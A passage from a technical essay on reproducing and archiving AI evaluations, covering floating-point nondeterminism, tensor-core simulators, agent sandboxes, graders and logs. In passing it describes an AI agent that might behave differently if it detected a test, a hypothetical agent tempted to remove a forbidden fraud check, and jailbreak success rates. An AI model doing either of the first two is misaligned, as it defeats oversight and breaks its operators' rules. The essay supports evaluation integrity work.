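The BF16 standard deviations are large, and the gaps between the highest and lowest results were even larger. This is partly because the contest has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was only about one point, even though nearly all of its answers differed between combinations. With BF16, an exact re-run of that test on a different system would have failed almost completely, but an equivalent re-run might well have succeeded.

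FP32 reduced the share of answers that differed to between 2 and 6 percent, depending on which of the paper's figures is right, but it takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each array to FP32 just before using it. The conversion is exact because every BF16 number is also an FP32 number. All the calculations take place in FP32, but the program uses 34 percent less memory than if it also stored the weights in FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 percent of the answers differed between combinations.

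LayerCast makes disagreements rare but doesn't fix the order of addition, so it can't guarantee an exact re-run. It also changes the calculation, so a model that the public used in BF16 would sometimes choose different tokens in FP32. An archive that adopted LayerCast would therefore need the developer to run the original test with it too.

Averaging over random samples can also make a score more stable. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 random answers to each problem, the model whose accuracy had varied by 9.2 points with greedy decoding varied by only 0.4 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because the averaged scores cover six combinations instead of 12. Even so, greedy decoding, which testers often choose to make their results repeatable, was less repeatable here than averaging.

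### Do refusals change too?

Most of this research measures scores on mathematics or other exams. Very few studies have looked at safety results, and those few used small models.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested the effect of batch size most directly. In the first experiment, Kadadekar gave safety tests and ordinary exam questions to three models of one to three billion weights, using greedy decoding. When the batch size changed, 0.51 percent of the safety labels changed, compared with 0.14 percent of the exam labels. But most of these changes were automatic scoring errors. One reviewer read 63 of the suspected cases and found only 17 real changes in behavior, which implies a rate of about 0.16 percent.

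In a larger experiment with 15 models, this time without a manual check, rates ranged from 0 to 2.39 percent. Models whose wording changed more often also changed their refusals more often. Of 240 changes, 159 were from compliance to refusal and 81 were the reverse, so they partly cancelled out in the overall score. Kadadekar then re-ran 55 suspected cases from the first experiment on the same type of chip, and 22 labels changed with vLLM's ordinary kernels, compared with none with the batch-invariant kernels.

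In a test of 1,000 harmful requests, a rate of 0.16 percent means that one or two answers change, and a rate of 2.39 percent means that about 24 do. If all 24 changed from refusing to helping, a model that had helped with 3 percent of the requests would now help with 5.4 percent.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reported much more variation. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion weights and had a grader model label each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Over five runs with greedy decoding, the label changed for 5 to 12 percent of the requests, depending on the model. At a temperature of 1, it changed for 13 to 24 percent. Labels changed especially often for requests for copyrighted text and rarely for requests about self-harm, so the choice of requests affects how repeatable a safety test is.

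Some of this variation came from the grader. One model gave the same answer all five times to 154 of the requests, yet for nine of those requests the grader labelled the identical answers differently. The grader also chose among three labels, which makes disagreement more likely than with two. Kadadekar's reviewer read the answers to remove scoring errors, but nobody did this for Larsen's test. Larsen's figures are therefore better evidence about the whole test, including its grader, than about the effect of rounding on the model.

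Pape and colleagues found the largest difference when they tested a seven-billion-weight model with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. The prompts' success rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between server programs. Hidden defaults such as Ollama's could account for much of that, as they did in the mathematics test. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) sets out a similar safety test for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them.

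These studies can't show how much refusals would vary in a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Before retiring such a model, its developer could measure this by running the safety test several times with different batch sizes and numbers of chips, and could archive the answers from every run.

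## Can the arithmetic of today's chips be preserved?

An exact re-run has to round every number as the original run did, even if the original chips no longer exist. A developer can run the original test in arithmetic that any later chip can repeat. If the test has already run on ordinary software, researchers can work out how the old chip rounds and write software that imitates it. Both methods have worked on small models.

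### Arithmetic that every chip does the same way

IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, defines an operation called fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once. The standard allows only one result for any given inputs, so two chips that carry out the same fused multiply-adds in FP32 and in the same order must agree to the last bit.

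In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used this to build ReproFuse, a replacement for a language model's matrix multiplications. Like LayerCast, it stores the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32, but it also fixes the order of addition, which LayerCast leaves to the chip maker's library.

Fast software often tries several ways of dividing up a matrix multiplication and keeps the quickest. Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same division on all three chips for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated it on the A100, the choice changed for one shape. ReproFuse skips the search and divides the work based only on the shape of the matrices.

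For a sum of 4,096 products, the kernel might use eight parts of 512. It adds up each part from the first product to the last, then adds the eight totals in order. The number of parts depends only on the length of the sum, not on how many cores the chip has. Some other kernels add each total as soon as it is ready. When Cooper and colleagues tried that on a single chip, 50 runs gave 50 different results for five of the six shapes they tested.

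ReproFuse also gives a request the same result at any batch size from 1 to 64. At 65 it switches to another way of dividing the work, which can change the result.

The label "FP32" doesn't guarantee standard arithmetic. On recent NVIDIA chips, software may round FP32 inputs to a shorter format called TF32 for speed. Cooper and colleagues had turned this off in PyTorch, but the setting didn't apply to kernels written in Triton, the language they used. They got the TF32 result every time unless they also specified standard arithmetic in each operation. An archive should therefore check a few results against a simple FP32 program rather than rely on the settings file.

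Cooper and colleagues tested the whole system by giving three models four sets of mathematics and science questions, using greedy decoding. The table shows how often at least two of the three chips produced different tokens for the same question.

| Model | Ordinary BF16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31–87% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71–100% | 0–0.51% | 0–0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89–100% | 0–0.51% | 0% |

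ReproFuse failed on one problem. On the H100, two tokens had the same score, while on the other chips one of them led by 0.0000038. The difference came from attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, because ReproFuse doesn't replace the chip's own kernel for that step. The H100's attention results differed by about 0.00000006 in the model's first layer, and the difference grew in later layers. Only one of 381,426 tokens changed, and the final answer to the problem stayed the same.

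ReproFuse's rules for adding numbers are short and don't depend on anything specific to NVIDIA. A programmer could implement them in the short C program described earlier, because C also has a fused multiply-add. The program's matrix multiplications should then match the original run exactly, which an ordinary C program can't achieve. If no chip in 2056 followed IEEE 754, software could still carry out the same steps using integer arithmetic, but more slowly.

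Nobody has shown in practice that the arithmetic of today's chips can be preserved. Cooper and colleagues used one chip at a time, all from NVIDIA, and they call getting the same results on different vendors' chips an open problem. An archival version of their method would need a fixed order of addition for attention and normalisation. It would also need its own formulas for functions such as exponentials and sines, because IEEE 754 doesn't require a particular result for those.

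ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. However, its matrix multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long as TF32 multiplications while the model generated tokens, and 5.6 times as long while it processed the request. A developer could accept that slowdown for a safety test but probably not for a public service. If only the test used ReproFuse, it would be repeatable but, as with LayerCast, would not use the public model's arithmetic.

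### How often a token changes

Cooper and colleagues also worked out how rounding differences lead to different tokens. They compared *g*, the gap between the two highest scores, with *Δ*, how much that gap shifts between two chips. They measured both in nats, and one nat is a difference of 1 between two scores.

A token can change only if the shift is larger than the gap. For small values, the share of tokens with a gap below *x* is about *ρx*, and *ρ* was between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat in their models. Half of all shifts widen the gap and do no harm, so the chance that a token changes is about

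*p* = ½ *ρ* |*Δ*|

and the chance that an answer of *L* tokens diverges is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

With ordinary BF16, the typical shift was 0.063 nats. If *ρ* is 0.1, *p* is about 0.3 percent, and about 96 percent of 1,000-token answers diverge. With LayerCast, the typical shift between the A100 and the L40S was 0.000018 nats, so with the same *ρ* only about 0.1 percent of 1,000-token answers diverge. These figures use a single typical shift. When Cooper and colleagues used the full range of shifts, their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates, which is close for such a simple formula.

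Under this formula, making the shift ten times smaller makes changes ten times rarer but never eliminates them. For the 300,000 tokens of the example test, LayerCast's shift gives an expected 0.27 changes, so the chance that every token matches is about 76 percent. That might satisfy a researcher, but a court would have more trouble with it, because a single mismatch could be due to rounding or to an altered record. Identical arithmetic at every step would rule out rounding as the cause.

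### What a tensor core does

Most models don't run in standard FP32 arithmetic. On NVIDIA chips they use tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices very quickly and round in their own way. AMD calls its equivalent units matrix cores. A programmer can repeat a calculation by reproducing only the arithmetic, without imitating the chip's memory, scheduling and thousands of other details.

For BF16 numbers, a tensor core in an A100 works as follows:

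1. It multiplies eight pairs of numbers and keeps every digit of the products.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the eight products and the running total, and shifts the other numbers to line up with it.
3. It cuts off whatever lies more than 24 binary places after the point.
4. It adds the nine numbers exactly, as if they were whole numbers, and cuts the result to the 23 places that FP32 can store.

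Because the addition in the last step is exact, the order within a group of eight makes no difference. The errors come from the cutting, and other generations cut in different places. The V100 of 2017 keeps 23 places and adds four products at a time, while the H100 keeps 25 and adds 16. As a result, the three chips can give different answers to simple sums:

| Sum | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
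| 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴ | 1 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| 1 + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁵ | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2⁻²³ |

In the second row, the A100 truncates each of the four small numbers before adding them, although their sum would have been large enough to change the result.

AMD's chips follow different rules. In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 with 16-bit inputs under the rules of AMD's MI300 generation. They got −0.25 instead of the correct −0.000001. With products this large, the chip keeps only multiples of 0.25 and rounds down, so a tiny negative number becomes −0.25. A chip that rounds towards zero would return 0.

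### Working out the rules from outside

NVIDIA and AMD don't publish these rules, and IEEE 754 doesn't specify them. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) points out that the standard leaves the details of adding up a list of numbers to whoever builds the hardware or software. Researchers therefore feed the chip carefully chosen numbers and infer the rules from its outputs.

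In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) describe a series of such tests. To find how many places the chip keeps, they add 1, −1 and a small number. The first two cancel, so the correct answer is the small number, and they make it smaller until the chip returns 0. An A100 returns 2⁻²⁴ correctly but returns 0 for 2⁻²⁵. To find how the chip rounds, they use 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ as the small number. The A100 returns 2⁻²⁴, so it must cut off the rest, because rounding to the nearest value would have given 2⁻²³.

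A researcher can find out which numbers a chip adds together by giving it a very large number, its negative and several tiny numbers. A tiny number disappears if the chip adds it in the same group as the large ones, but remains in the result if the large ones cancelled in an earlier group. Repeating the test with the numbers in different positions shows where each group begins and ends.

These tests find only what the researcher thought to look for. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) therefore wrote a model of each chip in MATLAB and compared it with the real chip on random inputs. Whenever their outputs differed, the researchers looked for the missing rule, corrected the model and repeated the comparison.

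They found this way that a sum can depend on which inputs were multiplied, even when the product is the same. They used a V100 to add 2⁻²³ twice to a product of 2.25. When the product came from 1.5 × 1.5, the chip returned 2.25 + 2⁻²², which is correct. When it came from 1 × 2.25, the chip returned 2.25. In the first case, the chip keeps the product as 2.25 × 2⁰. In the second, it has already stored the input 2.25 as 1.125 × 2¹, so the exponent is higher by one and each 2⁻²³ falls just below the last place it keeps. Khattak and Mikaitis found another rule, for extremely small numbers, only after a user reported a mismatch on GitHub.

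The resulting programs are short. MMA-Sim covers NVIDIA and AMD chips in about 2,800 lines of Python. Xie and colleagues count ten chip architectures but list results for nine. Apart from some codes for invalid results, MMA-Sim matched the hardware bit for bit on more than a million sets of random inputs for each instruction. Khattak and Mikaitis modelled 11 NVIDIA products, several of which had the same arithmetic. Hawkeye's simulators matched three NVIDIA generations on 100,000 random matrix multiplications.

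Random tests can't prove that a model of a chip's arithmetic is right. Khattak and Mikaitis point out that multiplying two lists of sixteen 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, so even ten million tests cover almost none of them. But several groups working separately largely agree, so a serious error in the common cases is unlikely.

### From one multiplication to a whole model

A tensor core handles only a few products at a time. Software determines how thousands of these small results are combined. On NVIDIA chips that software is often cuBLAS, the company's closed-source library, which selects among many kernels based on the shape of the matrices. NVIDIA doesn't fully document the order in which each kernel adds the results.

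Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, recovered these orders by the same method, using large numbers that cancel. In one case on NVIDIA's GB300, cuBLAS split a sum of 576 products into three parts of 192. They recorded each order as a short description, with fields such as the length of each part and the number format of the partial totals. They then wrote their own kernels from the descriptions, and the results matched those of cuBLAS exactly on all but 60 of the 110,813 random FP16 shapes they tested.

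The 60 exceptions are due to a bug in cuBLAS. When every number in both matrices is 1, a sum of 8,648 products should be 8,648, but for some shapes cuBLAS returns 8,640 because it leaves out the last eight. Anyone replaying an evaluation that used one of these shapes would have to leave out the same eight products to match the original result, but a programmer working from the mathematical definition would include them.

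Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, went furthest towards imitating a complete model. The paper aims to let outsiders check what a company's servers have computed, not to preserve old models, but the technical problem is much the same. Cankaya wrote a program in C and Python that imitates NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, and tested it with Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion weights. On an A100 with short inputs, the program predicted every bit of a full pass through the model, from the first array through all 36 layers to the token scores. In a separate test of one attention block with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched.

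The program had to reproduce more than the tensor cores, because NVIDIA chips also approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, with small errors that are the same every time. Cankaya ran the exponential instruction on every possible 32-bit input and saved the results in a four-gigabyte table. The program also had to match the slightly different cosines from NVIDIA's mathematics library, and a place where the compiler had merged a multiplication and an addition, so the result was rounded once instead of twice. The order of addition in normalisation depends on the version of PyTorch.

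This is a single pass through a small model, not a complete evaluation, but it shows that the differences between chips follow fixed rules that can be written down.

### The cost of replaying an evaluation

The only measured speeds are for single matrix multiplications. Hawkeye took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple laptop processor, depending on the number format and the chip it imitated. For BF16, that is about 1.4 billion multiply-and-add steps per second, roughly 100,000 times slower than an A100, which can do up to about 156 trillion. Badash and colleagues had not yet optimised their program.

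Cankaya's estimate is much lower. It starts from a server processor with a peak of 27 trillion operations per second, assumes that a program can use 60 percent of this, and allows for at least a tenfold slowdown from imitating the original chip's order of addition. The result is at most 0.8 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, but nobody has measured this speed.

The table applies both speeds to tests of 1,000 tasks. It assumes one step per token for each weight in use, and leaves out attention and the time to read the requests. In the last two rows, the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. In the last row, the model works as an agent and writes 100,000 tokens per task.

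| Test | Laptop processor, Hawkeye's measured speed | Server processor, Cankaya's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, 300 tokens per task | 10 days | 25 minutes |
| 100 billion weights in use, 300 tokens per task | 8 months | 10 hours |
| 100 billion weights in use, 100,000 tokens per task | about 230 years | 5 months |

The tasks are independent, so 1,000 laptop processors could finish the last test in about three months. Attention would add considerably to that time, because it compares every new token with up to 100,000 earlier ones. Even so, a well-funded institution could probably afford this today, and future computers should make it cheaper.

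A court may not need to replay every answer. In the earlier example, the developer reported 3 percent harmful answers when the true figure was 20 percent, so it must have replaced at least 170 of the 1,000 answers. A random sample of 30 answers would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one of those 170. Replaying 30 answers of 300 tokens each from the larger model would take about a week on one laptop processor at Hawkeye's speed.

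### What nobody can replay yet

Cankaya's program can't imitate some of the kernels that cuBLAS uses on the H100 for short inputs. With 100 tokens, 37.9 percent of the numbers in one multiplication were wrong. Yang and colleagues' tables, published three months later, cover cuBLAS on the H100 and might solve this, but nobody appears to have combined them with Cankaya's program. For attention, Yang and colleagues offer only a theoretical description. Cankaya imitated one widely used attention program, but other programs and later versions may add numbers in a different order.

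All the simulators are for NVIDIA and AMD chips, and the AMD work covers only single matrix operations. None of these projects covers Google's TPUs or Amazon's AI chips. If a developer ran its safety tests on one of those, someone would have to build a simulator from scratch.

Cooper and colleagues ran each model on a single chip, as did Cankaya, so neither project covers the sums that are split across several chips in a large model. Cankaya also didn't test the program on a model that uses different sets of weights for different tokens, although the program already handled every kind of arithmetic in the code of one such model. The models in these experiments had three to eight billion weights, while the largest models have trillions.

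Finally, a simulator can follow the original order of addition only if someone recorded what determined it. According to Cankaya, the record should include:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the developer divided the model among chips
- the version of every piece of software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at every step

If the server reads some requests while it writes answers to others, the record must also include the length and status of each request in the batch. None of this takes much space. If the example test ran in batches of 50, it would need about 6,000 steps, and their batch sizes would fit in a few kilobytes. But developers don't normally save batch sizes with a test result, and nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. The simplest precaution is to run the test on a server with no other users and save the complete schedule.

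Even a perfect record can't guarantee an exact re-run if a kernel adds numbers in an order that depends on timing inside the chip. Cankaya traced varying results from the model Kimi-K2-Thinking to the step that converts its 4-bit weights back to a larger number format. A developer who wants an exact re-run has to avoid timing-dependent kernels in the original test.

### Archiving a chip's arithmetic as text

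Researchers have now written much of a specification for an AI chip's arithmetic, of the kind Rothenberg wanted archives to store. It consists of a few thousand lines of code, some tables of function values and a list of the orders in which each kernel adds numbers. Everything except the tables is text, and it all takes up far less space than the weights of a large model.

Every model that ran on an A100 used the same tensor-core arithmetic, so one description covers them all. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the B200 has the same arithmetic for 16-bit numbers as the older H100, so one description of that arithmetic can cover both generations.

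A written description of a chip's arithmetic is not enough alone. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) compared MMA-Sim with AMD's MI300 chips in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*. The MMA-Sim paper gives 31 as the number of binary places the chip keeps at one point in the calculation, but the tests showed 32, which is the number in MMA-Sim's code. A programmer in 2056 who had only the paper would build a simulator that was almost right and would have no way to find the error.

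An archive should therefore keep the code, the description, and the real chip's outputs for a large set of test inputs. NVIDIA and AMD could save much of this effort by publishing the rules, but an archive should still keep those outputs to check the rules against.

Researchers can measure a chip's arithmetic only while working copies of the chip exist. An earlier study had reported that AMD's MI100 keeps three extra binary places when it adds. Khattak and colleagues found that it adds 16-bit products without losing any digits until the final rounding. They could correct the mistake because they had an MI100 to test.

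## What else must be kept for an evaluation to run?

A test can change with the date, even when the weights, code and arithmetic stay the same. Llama-3.2, one of the models in the ReproFuse experiments, has a prompt template (the fixed text that its input format requires) that inserts the current date into every request. Cooper and colleagues ran some of their comparisons over two days, so the same question could reach different chips as different tokens. The chips appeared to disagree on up to 37.6 percent of the prompts, but would have agreed had the date been the same. Cooper and colleagues then used a fixed date for all their published results.

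Using the same template in 2050 would change every prompt. For a test made of single questions, an archive can prevent this by saving the exact tokens of each request. That isn't enough for an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. What the agent reads at each step depends on what it did before, so an archive can't list all its inputs in advance.

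### The parts of an agent test

Suppose a safety test puts an agent on the server of an invented shop. A user asks the agent to speed up a payment program. The quickest way is to remove a fraud check, but the shop's rules forbid that. The agent reads the code, looks up documentation on a website, installs a software package and edits the program. A script then tests whether the fraud check still works, and a grader model reads the transcript to judge whether the agent was honest with the user about what it did.

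The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the harness starts from a container image. The table lists what the test depends on.

| Part | How it fails with age | Can an archive freeze it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | Facts in it go out of date, and solutions appear online | Yes, as text |
| Prompt template | It inserts the date, and later versions differ | Yes, with a fixed date |
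| System prompt (standing instructions) | The developer rewrites it | Yes, if the tester has the full text |
| Tools | New harness versions change their names or output | Yes, with the harness code |
| Sandbox image | Its recipe stops working, or no machine can run it | Yes, as a finished image |
| Time and memory limits | New machines are faster or slower | The numbers, but not their effect |
| Websites | They change, close or block automated visitors | Only as recordings or replicas |
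| Package servers | They remove old versions | Yes, by copying the packages |
| Grader model | Its provider withdraws it | Only with its weights and code |
| Scoring code | The software it depends on changes | Yes, including its errors |
| Safety filters | The developer updates or removes them | Only by the developer |

An agent can read the sandbox's clock, so the clock should show the original date. An agent that learned it was running in 2050 might suspect a test and behave differently.

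### When the harness and the tasks change

Testers often improve their harness and tasks, which makes old results hard to compare with new ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) documents one such change. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR replaced Vivaria, the harness it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute. It also added 73 tasks. It removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

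The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. To measure the effect of the harness alone, it ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses:

| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | With Inspect (minutes) |
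|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

These differences are within METR's wide margins of error. A more sensitive task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. On the new set of tasks, METR ran three models in both harnesses, and each model's two results differed by only one to three minutes.

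METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the part of the harness that handles tools. GPT-2's weights are public, so the obstacle to re-running it was the harness.

The code that turns task results into a final figure can also change. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the statistical model. Correcting it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. An archive should keep the result of every task and the original analysis code, so that a later reader can tell whether a figure changed because the analysis changed or because the task results did.

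Two testers can also get different scores for one model in the same month. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four public programs for the same science test and found four different wordings of the instructions and default temperatures from 0 to 1. These differences had little effect on a simple test, where one model scored between 74 and 80 percent, a range that could be chance with only 198 questions. The software that gives agents their instructions and tools mattered much more. On a coding benchmark, switching it changed GPT-5's result by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent.

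Epoch AI found that the company hosting an open model could matter even more. Some hosts returned empty or incomplete answers, and in one case a setting for how long the model should reason had no effect. A safety test might count an empty answer as a refusal, which would make the model look safer than it was. A later tester with a working copy of the model could then fail to reproduce the old score because the old score was wrong.

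### Limits on time and memory

An agent's result also depends on the machine that runs its commands. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It tested six settings for memory and processors, from exactly the amounts listed for each task to no limit. With no limit, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest setting, and the share of tasks that failed because of a technical fault fell from 5.8 percent to 0.5 percent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that single runs of agents can differ by 2.2 to 6 points with nothing changed, but Anthropic's statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference in success rate.

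Raising resources to about three times the listed amounts mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Raising them further helped the agent solve more tasks. In one statistics task, some models start by installing many packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. A model that writes the mathematics itself can still succeed under that limit.

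Anthropic recommends specifying both how much memory a container is guaranteed and the amount at which the system shuts it down. Terminal-Bench gave only one number, and Anthropic had enforced it more strictly than the official leaderboard did, so Anthropic's scores didn't match the leaderboard's.

Time limits can have a larger effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the failed runs on a repaired version of the same benchmark had run out of time. Under the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one harness than with another. Most of that gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long, so the lower-scoring harness had mainly been slower.

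A time limit in minutes would be nearly meaningless in 2050. The simple C program described earlier takes about 17 minutes per token for a model with a trillion weights, so a one-hour limit would stop the agent after three tokens. A much faster machine would let the agent try more approaches than it could in 2026. An archive should therefore record how long the original system took per token, so that a later harness can count that time instead of the real time. Time spent on the agent's own commands is harder to count this way, because the agent may run a program for which nobody recorded a time.

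### Packages and websites

Terminal-Bench's developers had people and AI models check the tasks before release, but within months users had reported more than 50 faults. Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair. In 12 of these, something outside the test had changed, such as a package or a website. In others, the instructions didn't match the scoring script or the limits were too tight. The repairs changed some agents' scores by up to 12 points, although the ranking of the 19 agents stayed much the same.

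A broken task can raise a score as well as lower it. In one case, a fault in the environment left the scoring script without the correct answer, so it accepted wrong ones. Repairing the fault lowered the success rate from 53.3 to 36.7 percent. In the shop example, if the package server had closed, the agent might give up before it touched the fraud check, and the test would record good behavior.

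Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a solution that its developers know to be correct. Running this solution shows whether the task still works, without using an AI model. Buchanan and colleagues relied on it to find outside changes because the cheaper AI models they tried as auditors often gave conflicting answers about them. A safety test could include two prewritten scripts, one that speeds up the program properly and one that removes the fraud check. If the two scripts no longer received different scores, a later tester would know that the environment had failed.

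An archive can avoid depending on package servers by copying the packages into the sandbox image. Websites are a bigger problem. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection based on real websites, and found that 47 percent no longer worked or had outdated solutions. *WebFovea* (2026) tested a web agent on 100 live tasks. Thirteen reference answers no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and the researchers couldn't reach 16 of the sites. They suggest saving a dated screenshot as evidence for each answer. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that websites use puzzles to keep out automated visitors and will probably become stricter.

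Testers have handled expired tasks inconsistently. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one team dropped 55 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another made tasks easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars instead of five. XLANG, which developed the computer-use test OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems in it, some caused by changed websites. Such repairs help people who test new models, but an archive needs the version of the test that the old model took, mistakes included. For this reason, the developers of one newer web benchmark promise in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) to archive every earlier version.

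A model with live internet access can also find the answers online. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. The score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent when Cursor restricted internet access and hid the code's history. By 2050, the web could contain many more published solutions to a test from 2026, so a re-run with open access would be a different test even if every original site had survived.

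### The grader model

A model used to grade answers is as difficult to preserve as the model under test. The grader is often a hosted model, which outsiders can't archive. Once the provider withdraws it, anyone repeating the test has to use a different grader, which may score the same answers differently.

Even the same grader can give very different results if its instructions change. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2 to 5.2 percent for GPT-4.1. The results varied most for requests for copyrighted text and didn't change at all for harassment.

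Zhang also tried other graders, but gave each a different four of the 12 sets of instructions, so their average rates aren't directly comparable. Sonnet had used all 12, however, so Zhang's detailed results allow a fairer comparison:

| Grader | Average harmful rate | Sonnet's average with the same instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

GLM-5 looks stricter than MiniMax M2 only because its instructions led to higher harm rates. With the same instructions, both graders' harm rates were about three points lower than Sonnet's.

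Changing the grader can also reverse the ranking of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment with prompts designed to defeat safeguards. With a grader based on fixed rules, the prompts succeeded 24 percent of the time against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

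In other tests, the choice of grader hardly matters. *Membrane* (2026), a paper on protecting agents, sent 14,584 saved grading requests to GPT-5-Mini, a model from a different family than the original grader. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, no result changed by more than 0.3 points. These results depended on whether the agent had refused, which is probably easier to judge than how harmful an answer is.

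An archive can prepare for a replacement by keeping the original grader's label for every answer. A new grader then labels the same answers. Suppose it flags a share *s* of those that the old grader called harmful and a share *f* of the rest. If the old grader would find a harmful rate of *p* in a new set of answers, the new grader should find

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

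For example, if *s* is 90 percent and *f* is 2 percent, and the new grader flags 46 of 1,000 answers, the old one would have flagged about 30. Without the correction, the harmful rate would seem to have risen by half.

This correction works only if the new grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders validated on one model's answers do worse on another's. The correction is therefore safer for re-running the same model than for comparing it with a model from 2056. A better precaution is to use a grader with public weights from the start and archive it with the test.

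### Filters around the model

Developers often put safety filters around a hosted model to block dangerous requests or answers. In the AgentHarm tests in *Membrane*, a block ended the run before the agent could use any tool. If the original test included such a filter but the archive has only the model, a re-run could show a much higher rate of harmful behavior even with no error in the weights or arithmetic.

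Only the developer can save the filter, which may itself be a model. The developer could also run the original test twice, with and without the filter, and record each time the filter blocks something. A later tester who has only the model could then compare their result with the one from the run without the filter.

### What evaluation logs record

Inspect writes a log for each test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*, the log has fields for the version of the test's code, whether that code had unsaved changes, the installed package versions, and the time and token limits. It also holds the messages, answers and scores, and can show whether another model answered instead of the intended one.

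These logs are compressed binary files by default. The JSON text version is typically eight times as large, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*. Text still seems the better choice for an archive, because the logs are small next to the weights and people will want to read them. The institute's *inspect log* lists a command that prints any log as JSON and another that prints a schema of the log's fields. Their output would give an archive something close to SIARD's table files and schemas.

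The log refers to many things that it doesn't contain. It gives the location of the test's data and code and the name of the sandbox's configuration file, but doesn't include the container image. If the code repository closes, nobody will be able to get the version of the program that the log identifies. By default, Inspect saves the raw requests and replies only for the first few calls to each model and for any errors, though the tester can ask it to save all of them.

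Other harnesses use their own formats. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a shared JSON format, with an optional second file for individual answers. By May 2026 they had collected more than 200,000 results from 31 formats. In 98 percent of the results, the service that ran the model was unknown or missing, and converting them to a shared format can't recover that information.

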